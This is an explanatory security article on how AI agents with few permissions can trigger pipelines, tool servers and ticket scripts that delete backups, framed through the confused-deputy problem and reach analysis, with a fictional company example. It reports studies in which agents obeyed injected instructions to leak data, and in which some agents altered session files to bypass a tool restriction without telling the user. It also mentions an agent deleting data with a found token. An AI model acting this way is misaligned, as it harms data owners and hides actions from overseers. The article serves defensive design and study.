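# How an AI agent can reach backup deletion through pipelines and tools that hold their own credentials

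## Agents, automation, credentials and backups

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as those for searching logs, running commands, querying databases or filing tickets. Companies now give agents routine work on the systems behind their websites and internal services. Engineers had automated much of that work long before agents arrived, and the automation has its own, often powerful, accounts and keys. An agent with very limited rights may still be able to start this automation. What the agent can reach this way matters most for backups, because a company that loses both its data and its backups has nothing left to restore from.

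### From a tool call to an action

A language model produces only text, and the software around it turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers building on its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer's application sends the model a list of operations and the inputs each one expects. To use one, the model outputs a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments. The application reads the request, runs the operation and sends back the result. The model may then make another request, and the loop ends when it makes no more. Anthropic's own servers run the code for a few tools, including web search.

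A program other than the model therefore performs every action, and that program needs the access the action requires. The model receives only the tool's description and its result, which don't have to show which account the tool used or what else that account could have done.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any model request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or otherwise act on information. The paper notes that the actor choosing the action, the user who wanted the task done, the runtime holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may be four different parties. Older access controls usually had fewer parties to track. This separation brings back the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who lacks it.

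In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) represents an agent as a tuple, A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the model, T its tools, E the environment in which the tools run, and P the authority and privileges available to the agent. P is the hard one to specify. Goel also assumes that agents are benign but fallible. They try to follow instructions, but they can misread them, make mistakes or take direction from hostile text in a file they were asked to read. Any of these failures is enough for an agent to start the wrong job.

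### Identities, roles and credentials

An identity is an account to which an organisation attaches permissions. A permission is an action the access rules let the identity perform directly, such as reading a log or deleting a database. People have user accounts, and programs typically have service accounts, which Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes as accounts for applications and computing workloads. If an engineer attaches a service account to a virtual machine, the applications on that machine can act as the account. Other users and programs may have permission to impersonate the service account, and by doing so they can access everything it can.

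On Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform, a role is an identity that has permissions but no password or permanent key, and it isn't tied to one person. AWS's *IAM roles* (IAM is Identity and Access Management, the platform's access-control service) explains how roles work. A user or program assumes the role and receives temporary credentials for it. The role's trust policy specifies who may assume it, and its permissions policy lists what the holder may do. During the session, the holder has the role's permissions instead of its own.

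One role can also assume another, which AWS calls role chaining, and the second role can be in a different account. AWS limits a chained session to one hour, which is long enough to delete backups.

A credential is the key, password or token that lets its holder act as an identity. AWS warns that an ordinary user's access keys do not expire, so a copied key works until somebody revokes it. A role's credentials expire automatically. Google Cloud also advises customers to avoid service account keys wherever a safer method exists.

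In an interview for Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues that an agent should always have its own identity. When it works for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, so that the agent can do only what both are allowed to do and the logs show both names. Thakker rules out lending the agent a person's login, because the agent would then have all of that person's access and nobody could tell their actions apart.

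### How a cloud provider decides on a request

Before a request takes effect, authentication establishes which identity sent it, and authorization then determines whether that identity may perform the requested action. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, authorization depends on the action, the resource it would affect, the identity making the request (the "principal"), circumstances such as the time and network address, and facts about the resource such as its tags.

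AWS denies every request by default. A policy can allow an action, but an explicit denial in any applicable policy overrides every allowance. An organisation can also limit the permissions available in whole accounts. These limits grant no permissions, but they block any action outside them, even if the identity's own policy allows it. With some exceptions, the account's root user, the login that created the account, is always allowed to act on the account's resources.

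When a request crosses from one account to another, both the caller's own policy and a policy in the account that owns the resource must allow it. Within a single account, permission from either the caller's policy or the resource's policy is enough for most resources. AWS (2025) makes an exception for roles and encryption keys, whose trust policies and key policies must explicitly allow access.

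All of this concerns the identity that sends the request. Which person or program prompted the request affects the decision only if someone has arranged to pass that information along and written a rule that uses it.

### Four kinds of automation

A build runner is the machine or container that executes the jobs that test and release a company's software. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a file stored with the code defines a workflow of one or more jobs. The workflow starts when someone proposes a code change, opens an issue, calls an interface or presses a button, or when a scheduled time arrives. The runner needs credentials because a release has to change something in the cloud, and GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes two ways to supply them. The older way is to store a cloud password or key with GitHub and present it on every run. In the newer way, GitHub issues each job a signed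 token that identifies the repository and the workflow. The cloud provider checks the token against conditions set in advance on a role, then gives the job access that ends when the job does. This leaves no long-lived secret to steal, but the job still has all the role's permissions while it runs. Goel observes that an agent may be tightly confined in a container while the workflows it triggers run with production credentials and the right to deploy.

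Infrastructure as code replaces manual changes to servers, databases and storage with files that describe what should exist. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* explains how one widely used tool applies these files. Terraform compares them with a record of what already exists, lists what it would create, update or destroy, and makes the changes once they are approved. Deleting a few lines from a file can therefore lead Terraform to delete a database. The tool makes its changes under an identity called the deployment role, which needs broad permissions because it must be able to build and remove everything in the files. AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation* covers Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, which uses the caller's credentials unless someone specifies a service role. With a service role, engineers no longer need permission to alter each resource themselves, though they still need permission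 to pass that role to the tool. AWS recommends using a service role partly because it stops engineers from making changes by hand.

A tool server offers an agent functions to call and carries them out on other systems. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* describes how an application gets a list of a server's tools and then calls one by name, which may write to a database, change files or trigger other logic. The server needs credentials for the systems it connects to. Bytebase's *What is a database MCP server* describes a server that logs in to a database with connection details a person has pasted into its configuration. The agent never holds these details, so nobody can trick the model into revealing the password, but this doesn't limit what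 the server's account may do in the database.

Such servers are common. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, which found that 88% require credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password.

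A ticketing integration connects the system where staff file requests to the systems that can fulfil them. When a ticket of a certain type arrives, or when someone approves it, a script may reset a password, enlarge a disk or retire a server. The person filing the ticket usually has no access to those systems, so the script acts under a service account. On a smaller scale, opening an issue on GitHub can start a workflow that labels it. For an agent that sorts support tickets, Thakker recommends read access to the queue and write access only to routing and labels. How much the agent can do with that access depends on what the automation does when a label changes.

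### Backups, snapshots and the backup account

A backup is a copy of data that its owner can use to restore the original. A snapshot captures a disk or database at one moment. Cloud providers can make one quickly and normally keep it in the same account as the original, where it is convenient for undoing recent mistakes. Backup services call each stored state a recovery point and group recovery points in a vault, a container with its own access rules. A company that backs up a database every night and keeps each copy for thirty days can restore the database to any of about thirty points in time.

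A retention rule sets how long each backup copy is kept. When that period ends, the backup service deletes the copy, since old copies cost money and may hold personal data that the company has no right to keep. Because deletion is a routine part of running backups, some identity must be able to do it. A retention lock prevents deletion before a set date, for some identities or for all of them.

Each cloud account has its own identities, policies and administrators, so a company can protect its backups by copying them from the production account, where its live systems run, into a second account used only for backups. An administrator's error in production, or an intruder with full control there, then does not affect the copies, because a production identity can act in the backup account only if it has been granted permission there. A company may grant that permission because somebody has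 to create vaults and adjust retention as databases are added and removed, and it is tempting to do that with the same files that create the databases.

Most companies also encrypt their backups. Restoring an encrypted copy requires both the copy and the use of its key, and the two can be in different accounts.

### An example company

Larkfield Parcels is a fictional delivery company with a production account and a backup account. Its operations team uses an agent to investigate faults and handle small requests. The agent has its own identity, which is one of five that matter in this example.

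| Identity | What uses it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The operations agent | Read logs, start the deployment workflow, call the database tool server, open tickets |
| Deployment role | The infrastructure-as-code tool, on the workflow's runner | Manage production resources; assume the vault-administrator role |
| Vault-administrator role | Whoever assumes it from the deployment role | Manage the vault in the backup account and the copies in it |
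| Tool server's service account | The database tool server | Work in the production database |
| Ticket automation's service account | The scripts that act on tickets | Carry out the requests that tickets describe |

When the deployment workflow starts, its runner obtains temporary credentials for the deployment role. The platform team gave that role access to the vault-administrator role so that a new database and its backup settings could go live in one step. Before the company had an agent, the database team set up the tool server's account and the service desk set up the account for tickets.

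Larkfield keeps database snapshots in the production account for quick repairs and copies each one to the vault in the backup account. It encrypts the copies with a key that it keeps in production, and it has set no retention lock.

The first row of the table shows the four entries in the agent's permission list. The agent cannot assume any role or delete anything in either account. An auditor still can't conclude from this list that the backups are safe, because the agent may be able to trigger pipelines or tools that delete backups with their own credentials.

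## What a confused deputy is, and which agent cases count

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a requester that the requester is not allowed to do. The term dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described how a compiler had destroyed a company's billing records about eleven years earlier. Security researchers now apply the term to AI agents, but they disagree about what role the agent plays and whether the failure requires an attacker. Without a settled definition, it is hard to say which backup losses involve a confused deputy and which have a simpler cause.

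### Hardy's compiler

The company was Tymshare, which sold time on its computers to outside customers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX, and customers could name a file to receive its debugging output.

Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which language features people used, so they made the compiler record statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the billing file.

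A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had a license for SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy doesn't say that the user meant any harm.

Hardy finds a flaw in each obvious repair. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output to them. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it but became wrong when someone gave the compiler the license. To notice this, that person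 would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file.

The platform team at Larkfield Parcels made a similar change when it let the deployment role assume the vault-administrator role. This changed what every existing way of starting the workflow could do.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. A request to open BILL on the user's authority would then correctly fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, including some that didn't concern files.

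### A definition in four clauses

In *Proof-of-Continuity*, Gallo (2026) reduces the story to a relation between two parties. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning operation o on resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges party p holds. A confused deputy occurs when all four clauses below hold for some user U, deputy D and privilege (o, r). In the last column's hypothetical example, Larkfield's agent starts the deployment workflow with settings that remove a database and its backups.

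| Clause | Hardy's compiler | Larkfield Parcels |
|---|---|---|
| (o, r) ∉ Priv(U) | The user may not write to BILL | The agent may not delete copies in the vault |
| (o, r) ∈ Priv(D) | The compiler may write to files in SYSX | The workflow's runner may delete them, through the roles it can assume |
| U sends a request to D | The user runs the compiler and names BILL | The agent starts the workflow with those settings |
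| As a consequence, D executes (o, r) | The compiler overwrites BILL | The runner deletes the copies |

The clauses don't mention deception or attack, and they are too broad. Whenever a user ran Tymshare's compiler normally, it wrote to STAT, which the compiler could write to and the user presumably could not. This satisfies all four clauses, even though the compiler was working as its owners intended.

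Gallo therefore adds two conditions: the request must designate the target, and the requester must not have been entitled to cause the action. Someone may be entitled to cause an action without being allowed to perform it themselves. A customer who pays through a payment gateway has no access to the banking system but is entitled to make the gateway move the money, so the gateway isn't confused. The compiler isn't confused when it records statistics either, because the user doesn't choose that file. Overwriting BILL is a confused-deputy failure because the user chose the file and had no right to have anything written there.

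Whether an agent case counts as a confused deputy often depends on the agent's entitlement, which is what system owners meant the agent to bring about through their systems. The agent's permission list doesn't include this, only the actions the agent may perform and the systems it may start. Entitlement also differs from the agent's reach, which is everything it can cause.

### Ambient authority

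Hardy's compiler supplied only a file name, and the operating system applied whatever rights the compiler had, so the compiler used its license without selecting it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. File access on Unix works this way, because a program requests a file without presenting a particular credential for it, and the request succeeds or fails.

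The danger comes from separating the name of a resource from the right to use it. At Tymshare, the user supplied the file's name, the license supplied the right to write to it, and the operating system combined the two, although nobody had decided that this user should be able to write to that file.

Hardy proposed that a request should carry a capability, which is a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT, and the user would hand over another for the debugging file. Users who had no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, so the compiler wouldn't need to check names. Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system called KeyKOS on this principle.

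Capabilities make the mistake easier to avoid, but badly written programs can still make it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a program that tries every key it has until one fits. Because it doesn't keep track of what each key is for, it can be as confused as the compiler.

Cloud automation commonly works more like Tymshare's operating system than like KeyKOS. A runner that has assumed the deployment role can use that role's credentials for every request it sends, whichever database the request names. If an agent supplied the name, the cloud provider still checks whether the role, rather than the agent, may delete that database.

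### The agent as deputy and the agent as requester

Most writing on agents and confused deputies treats the agent as the deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this version. It represents permissions as a set R of pairs, each linking a party to something it may access. A confused-deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user gets the agent to access a target for which (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent answers using the access it has for administrative work.

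Siu and colleagues classify an attack as indirect prompt injection rather than a confused deputy attack when the instruction comes from text the agent reads, such as an email, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), however, defines a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content turns toward an attacker's goal. Surapani and colleagues also describe prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the human user's authority. Gallo's clauses cover both attacks if planting text for an agent to read counts as sending it a request.

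The agent can also be the requester, as in the Larkfield column of the table. It lacks the permission itself and triggers a more privileged system that has it. This is the role that matters for an agent with few permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the more privileged system is another agent.

As written, Siu and colleagues' formula doesn't cover the Larkfield case, because it requires the agent to have access to the target and Larkfield's agent has no access to the vault. The formula does cover the case if the agent takes the user's place and the runner takes the agent's. It is also as broad as Gallo's original clauses, because it would cover an agent built to fetch records for people who cannot fetch them directly.

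The two positions need different fixes. When the agent is the deputy, removing its access to the personnel database solves the problem. Larkfield's agent has no vault access to remove, so the platform team would have to stop it from starting the workflow or change what the workflow does on its behalf.

An agent can be a deputy and a requester at the same time. Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a support message, and Larkfield's agent reads the message and starts the workflow. The agent is then a deputy for the outsider, who had no right to start anything, and a requester to the runner.

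An agent can have permission to use a tool and still use it in an unacceptable way. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three software kits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a fixed policy before running it. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, a model output contained a call to change the payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's standard code ran it. The same gap exists when an agent is allowed to start a deployment workflow and nothing checks what each run will delete.

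### Hard cases

If an agent finds a token in a configuration file and uses it to delete a backup, this is not a confused-deputy failure, because no intermediary has contributed permissions of its own. The agent acts as the token's identity, and the service correctly checks that identity's permissions. The fault lies in leaving a powerful credential where the agent could read it. The PocketOS deletion, in which an agent deleted a software company's data with a token it had found, is an example. A found token can still lead to a confused deputy if it only lets the agent start a pipeline that holds other credentials.

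The difference may not be obvious from logs. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which some agents called a tool server with session files that belonged to other test runs. The server recorded those calls under the runs that owned the files, so one agent that had obeyed the rules appeared to have leaked data.

An agent that has too many permissions doesn't count either, at least when it is the one making the request. If someone gave Larkfield's agent permission for vault deletion, it could delete backups without any intermediary, and an ordinary permission review would find the problem. The agent would become a deputy only when it used that permission for somebody who lacked it. Miller and colleagues distinguish the two faults. In their account, the compiler had access it was supposed to have and used it for the wrong purpose. A company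 can remove every unnecessary permission and still have a confused deputy, because a deployment role may need to delete databases.

The hardest case is a pipeline that does what its owner intended for every developer. Suppose Larkfield's platform team built the workflow so that any developer could retire a database along with its backups, and later let the agent start it too. All four of Gallo's original clauses hold, but under the added conditions this is legitimate delegation, like the payment gateway, provided the team meant to entitle the agent as well. The agent can still delete backups this way, so anyone looking for paths to backup deletion has to include this one.

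The team may have taken that proviso for granted, assuming that a person would notice a wrong database name before starting the run. Baig and colleagues find a similar assumption in services that let a caller name a customer account and then check whether the caller has access to it. Such a service works well when the caller is a fixed program, because an outsider can't change which account the program names without changing its code or stealing its credentials. But a language model's choice of account can depend on any text it has read. If the owner of a pipeline never considered agents, a reviewer should treat the agent's entitlement as undecided and ask the owner. Gallo's model can't be used to decide this, because it takes as given the rules that translate one system's permissions into another's. Gallo classes an overly generous rule as a policy error.

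An agent's honest mistake can count as a confused deputy case. For example, Larkfield's agent might misread a request and have the workflow delete copies that the agent wasn't entitled to delete. *Delegation Without Trust* would exclude this because its definition requires injected content, but Gallo's clauses refer only to permissions and causes. The broader reading suits backups better, since the same missing check allows both the attack and the mistake, and Goel's benign but fallible agents can make the mistake without any attacker. The motive still matters when investigators decide whether to look for an intruder. If the agent was entitled to retire either of two databases and picked the wrong one, the failure is an ordinary error and not a confused deputy case.

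A chain of two deputies also counts. Larkfield's runner is only one deputy, even though it assumes the deployment role and then the vault-administrator role, because the same program acts under both. There would be two deputies if the ticket automation could start the deployment workflow. The agent would file a ticket, the ticket script would start the workflow, and the runner would delete the backups.

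Suppose the platform team had entitled the ticket script to retire databases for the service desk. A reviewer who looked only at the last step would find nothing wrong, because the script was entitled to make its request. But the agent that filed the ticket was not entitled to have backups deleted, so the reviewer has to compare the final action with what the chain's initiator was entitled to do. Surapani and colleagues note that in a well-formed chain, authority can only shrink as one party delegates to the next. Here the permissions in use grow at each step. *DelegateGuard* (2026) traces a related group of agent failures to delegation that doesn't shrink authority, where a subtask receives more than it needs and keeps it too long.

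Gallo proves that an ordinary check at the last step can't catch a confused deputy. If a rule depends only on the operation, the resource and whether the requester holds a credential that allows it, two requests that match on all three must get the same decision, even if one began with an administrator and the other with an agent. To tell them apart, the rule needs some information about what caused each request. Gallo also shows that a rule without such information can't exclude confused deputies as long as intermediaries hold their own authority in addition to what the requester passed to them. Gallo proposes carrying evidence of the origin through every step.

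That still requires someone to identify the origin. Gallo acknowledges that a program under an attacker's influence could treat an action caused by a request as its own. The origin can also be unclear with a scheduled job. If an agent edits an infrastructure file and a nightly job applies it, the schedule triggers the job, but the agent chose what it would delete. The edited file is best treated as the request, because it designates the target.

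### Whether a model can check whose authority it uses

Tymshare's engineers could change the compiler so that it used the right authority every time. Baig and colleagues argue that no comparable repair exists when the deputy is a language model. They call a deputy stochastic if it meets three conditions: it holds more authority than the current request needs and selects which part to use; nothing guarantees that it selects correctly; and it receives instructions and data through a single channel.

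Baig and colleagues base their argument mainly on the fact that a model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as text. The classical repairs give the deputy an unforgeable reference or program it to check whose authority it is using. Both assume that the deputy can reliably tell instructions from data. Telling a model to be careful only adds more text, which competes with whatever an attacker has written. Passing any number of tests limits the likely failure rate but doesn't rule out failure. They conclude that a system's security should not depend on the model choosing correctly.

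David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can send a database a command and a user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

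Baig and colleagues tested eight model configurations on a hotel-management task in which only the tool server held database credentials. Each agent was working on one hotel for a user with access to three. In some trials, an instruction to fetch another hotel's records appeared in text posing as a system directive or inside a guest's note. When the tool let the agent specify a hotel, 46 of 132 trials with this instruction leaked data. Leaks varied widely by model, occurring in 27 of 36 trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18 of 36 for GPT-5.4 mini, but in none of 26 for Claude Opus 5 and none of 30 across three versions of GPT-5.6. Mellafe Zuvic reports a similar spread in a sandboxed comparison of 27 models, where malicious text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action at an average rate of 60%, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models,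 one of which never attempted it.

These results don't rule out making a model reliable. Some models recognised every attack in the hotel test, so they can evidently learn to treat instructions and data differently, even though the input format doesn't enforce it. But zero failures in 30 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%, according to the reported interval, which is far too high for an action that destroys backups. The rate may also change when a company switches models or its supplier updates one, even if the company's own code stays the same.

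In another part of the hotel test, the user asked, in a normal business tone, for a comparison with another hotel. Agents requested the data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time because the user's credentials covered that hotel. Baig and colleagues count these as leaks, which is debatable, because a manager with access to three hotels may well want to compare them. To judge the request, a model would need to know what the user was entitled to for this particular task, and the request didn't include that information. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would lack it. Siu and colleagues likewise argue that real systems can only approximate the ideal of identifying which input caused an action and where that input came from. Reid and colleagues add that models generally don't learn in training to question a requester's authority.

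When the agent is the requester, the deputy is often an ordinary program. Engineers can make a runner or a ticket script apply the same check every time, but they can't count on the agent to send only good requests or to stop when a tool refuses. In one arm of the hotel test, the researchers removed the option to specify a hotel. Twelve of the 56 agents that received the comparison request got the data anyway, by altering or replacing the file that recorded which hotel their session covered. None told the user. Eleven ran on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4 mini, while no agent running on Claude or GPT-5.6 did this. Agents with a command line could change that file in the test, but the production system uses signed tokens that an agent can't forge.

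If the ticket automation itself uses a language model to decide which requests to fulfil, that deputy is stochastic too, so a dependable check has to come after the model's decision and before the deletion. *DelegateGuard* places a check at this point for operations that move data. The model proposes an upload, an email or a new delegate, and a monitor outside the model allows or blocks it.

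## Why an agent's permission list understates what it can cause

A company can put a check before a deletion only if it knows an agent can cause that deletion. The list of permissions attached to the agent's identity leaves out what the agent can cause through other programs. Researchers have studied such indirect effects since the 1970s, including to what extent they can be calculated.

### Permission and authority

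In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) distinguishes permission from authority. A permission lets a program act on something it can access directly. Authority, which means the same as reach, covers every effect the program can cause, directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. In Miller's example, Bob has no permission to write to the password file on a Unix computer, but he may send messages to Alice, who does. If Alice writes whatever text Bob asks for, Bob has the authority to write to the file.

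Bob's authority depends on Alice's behaviour as well as on the permissions. If she began refusing his requests, he would lose it without any change to the access rules. Even a complete list of everybody's permissions therefore wouldn't settle what Bob can cause. (Miller and colleagues use "authority" more loosely, for any ability to access a resource, so their term "ambient authority" doesn't depend on this distinction.)

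Miller adapted the idea from *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (Bishop and Snyder, 1979), which deals with reading files. In their example, Baker is not allowed to read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox. Charlie copies the file into the mailbox at Baker's request, and Baker reads the copy. Bishop and Snyder call this de facto acquisition. In de jure acquisition, Baker would have used a right to read the file itself. A third user, Abel, can take over Baker's rights and read the mailbox too, perhaps while Charlie believes only Baker will see the copy.

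Suppose a company wants to be sure that Bob can never affect some resource. Checking his current permissions is trivial. A more careful reviewer might also estimate which permissions Bob could acquire later, assuming the worst of everyone who could grant them. Miller classes both methods as unsafe, because Bob may affect the resource through an intermediary without ever acquiring a permission for it. A safe method has to estimate authority, and Miller relates three sets:

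EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA is the authority Bob will eventually have. Nobody can feasibly calculate it in general, because it depends on what every program along the way will do. TA assumes that those programs might do anything their permissions allow. It is easy to calculate, but a reviewer who relies on it will reject many harmless arrangements. BA is smaller because it accounts for the known behaviour of some programs. An effect missing from either BA or TA is also missing from EA, so either can show that an effect is impossible. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of these terms.

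Good security practice can make a permission list misleading. Miller describes a technique in which Alice lets Bob use a resource through a small forwarding program, which passes on his requests and which she can switch off. Karger and Herbert had proposed giving security officers a list of everyone permitted to access a resource. Bob wouldn't appear on that list, because his permission is for the forwarder. By limiting his access this way, Alice also hides it from the officer. Larkfield did much the same when it let its agent start a workflow instead of giving the agent a powerful cloud role.

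### Reach as a fixed point

A reviewer can calculate reach by starting with the agent's permissions and repeatedly adding what its deputies can do. Let P be the set of actions the agent's identity may perform, after any denials and account-wide limits. For each deputy d, let T(d) be the actions that set it off and E(d) the effects the agent can obtain from it. Then:

R₀ = P

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ ⋃ { E(d) : T(d) ∩ Rₙ ≠ ∅ }

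Each round keeps everything found so far and adds the effects of every deputy that something in the set can trigger. The reviewer stops when a round adds nothing, so the final set, R, is a fixed point. A round can add something only by triggering a new deputy, so a company with k deputies needs at most k rounds, plus one to confirm that the set has stopped growing.

Suppose Larkfield also has a nightly job that deletes expired archive files at an outside storage company, and the job reads the retention period from a table in the production database. If the reviewer assumes that the agent can get each deputy to do anything its credentials allow, the calculation is as follows.

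| Round | Added to the agent's reach | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read logs, start the deployment workflow, call the database tool server, open tickets | The agent's own permissions |
| 1 | Manage production resources; manage the vault and its copies; work in the production database; carry out ticket requests | The workflow's runner, the tool server and the ticket scripts |
| 2 | Delete archive files at the storage company | The nightly job, which reads a table the agent can now change |
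| 3 | Nothing | |

The permission list, P, is only R₀. Later rounds can only add effects, so everything on the list is within the agent's reach (P ⊆ R). The two are equal if the agent can't trigger any deputy that adds an effect. If vault deletion is on the list, the agent can cause it, but a reviewer who doesn't find it there still has to work through the later rounds.

The table probably overstates what the agent can do, because it counts every permission each deputy has as the agent's. A deputy that runs one fixed script might use very few of them.

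### Starting a job, choosing its parameters and supplying its code

The more of the deputy's work the agent controls, the more E(d) contains. With the least control, the agent can only start a job that always does the same thing. Suppose one Larkfield workflow refreshes a test database from the latest snapshot. Even if the runner holds the deployment role throughout, the agent can't redirect it to the vault, so E(d) contains only the refresh.

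The agent still decides when and how often the job runs, which can affect what gets deleted. For example, a job might make a new backup and then delete all but the latest thirty. Running it every night keeps a month of history, but an agent stuck in a retry loop could start it thirty times in an afternoon and delete every backup made before then.

An agent that can also choose the job's parameters can cause the effects of any value the job accepts. If V is the set of accepted values, then E(d) is the union of E(d, v) over all v in V. A workflow that retires any of Larkfield's databases by name lets the agent retire all of them, while one that accepts only the names of three test databases adds just those three. The runner may have the same credentials in both cases, since only the workflow's check on the name needs to differ.

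Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* uses two Unix commands that can copy a file to show why a program that receives file names needs broad access. `cp` receives two file names as text and opens the files itself. Because the user might name any file, `cp` has to run with access to all of the user's files. With `cat`, the user's command shell can open both files first and pass them to `cat`, which then needs access only to those two, although on ordinary systems it still runs with all the user's access. A workflow that accepts a database name as text resembles `cp`, because its role must cover every database that anyone might legitimately name.

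The agent has the most control when it supplies the code or configuration that the deputy runs. E(d) then includes everything the deputy's identity is allowed to do, in any order, along with the ability to trigger other deputies. Reading the existing workflow doesn't help the reviewer, because the agent can replace it. In Miller's terms, the behaviour-based estimate BA is no smaller than TA for this deputy.

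A system can run someone else's code without giving them more access. In Miller's capability model, a loader starts a new program from code and a set of references, both supplied by the requester, so the program begins with no access that the requester lacked. A build runner instead takes code from whoever last changed the repository and runs it with the deployment role's credentials.

How much control an agent has over a job depends on what the job reads as well as on the trigger. If a workflow without parameters applies the infrastructure files in the repository, an agent that may edit those files can supply its configuration. The reviewer has to find out what the job reads and whether the agent can write any of it, including through another deputy. An agent might gain this ability only in a later round, as it does with the retention table in the Larkfield example. The calculation can allow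 for this by recomputing E(d) whenever the agent's control over a deputy increases. Greater control never removes effects, so the set still only grows, and with three degrees of control at most 3k rounds can add anything.

### How far anyone can compute reach

The calculation so far assumes fixed access rules, but a deployment role may be able to create new roles, attach permissions to them and decide who can assume them. Miller and colleagues point out that a table of access rights doesn't fully describe a system without the rules for changing the table. It is harder to determine whether some sequence of permitted changes could give an identity a right it doesn't have now.

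In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a right can leak. Their model is a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a user or process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that subject has to that object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

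The proof constructs an access system that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each subject represents one square of the machine's tape, and ownership rights link the squares in order. Other rights record the symbols on the tape and the machine's position and state. One right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every access system whether a right will leak. Harrison and colleagues add that the question can be undecidable even when the set of commands is fixed and only the starting point varies.

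Miller and Shapiro say this result shows only that it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules that make the question undecidable. They complain that people often misread it as ruling out an answer for any system. Harrison and colleagues give an algorithm for systems in which every command performs just one operation, though they consider such systems unrealistic. *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected an error in the proof of how hard that case is. If nobody can create new subjects or objects, the question is always decidable, but answering it probably takes exponential time. A company therefore can't expect an exact answer for arbitrary access rules just because it has a finite number of accounts.

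In their 1976 model, Harrison and colleagues count a right as leaked even if the same command removes it immediately, which lets them represent one subject reading a file through another. By that standard, a runner that holds vault permissions for only a few minutes still counts. They also recommend removing trustworthy subjects from the matrix before testing it, since an administrator who can grant anything would make every system look unsafe. Larkfield's reviewer could therefore remove the human administrators but would have to leave the runner in. Although the runner may belong to the company, it acts on the agent's requests, and removing it would also remove the agent's path to the vault from the matrix.

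O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, sets this theorem beside a more encouraging result from the same year. Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system for which the question is decidable in time proportional to the system's size. This is the take-grant model, and Bishop, in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets out its four rules for a graph in which arrows represent rights:

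- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has to z.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has to z.
- Create: x can create a new subject or object and have any rights to it.
- Remove: x can give up its rights to y.

Because the take-grant rules are fixed, a reviewer can determine, without trying out sequences of changes, whether a party could obtain a right. Subjects connected by take or grant arrows form an "island", and each member can obtain any right that another member has. The reviewer checks whether a chain of islands, linked by certain kinds of path, connects the party seeking the right to one that has it. This check takes linear time, even if subjects can create an unlimited number of new objects.

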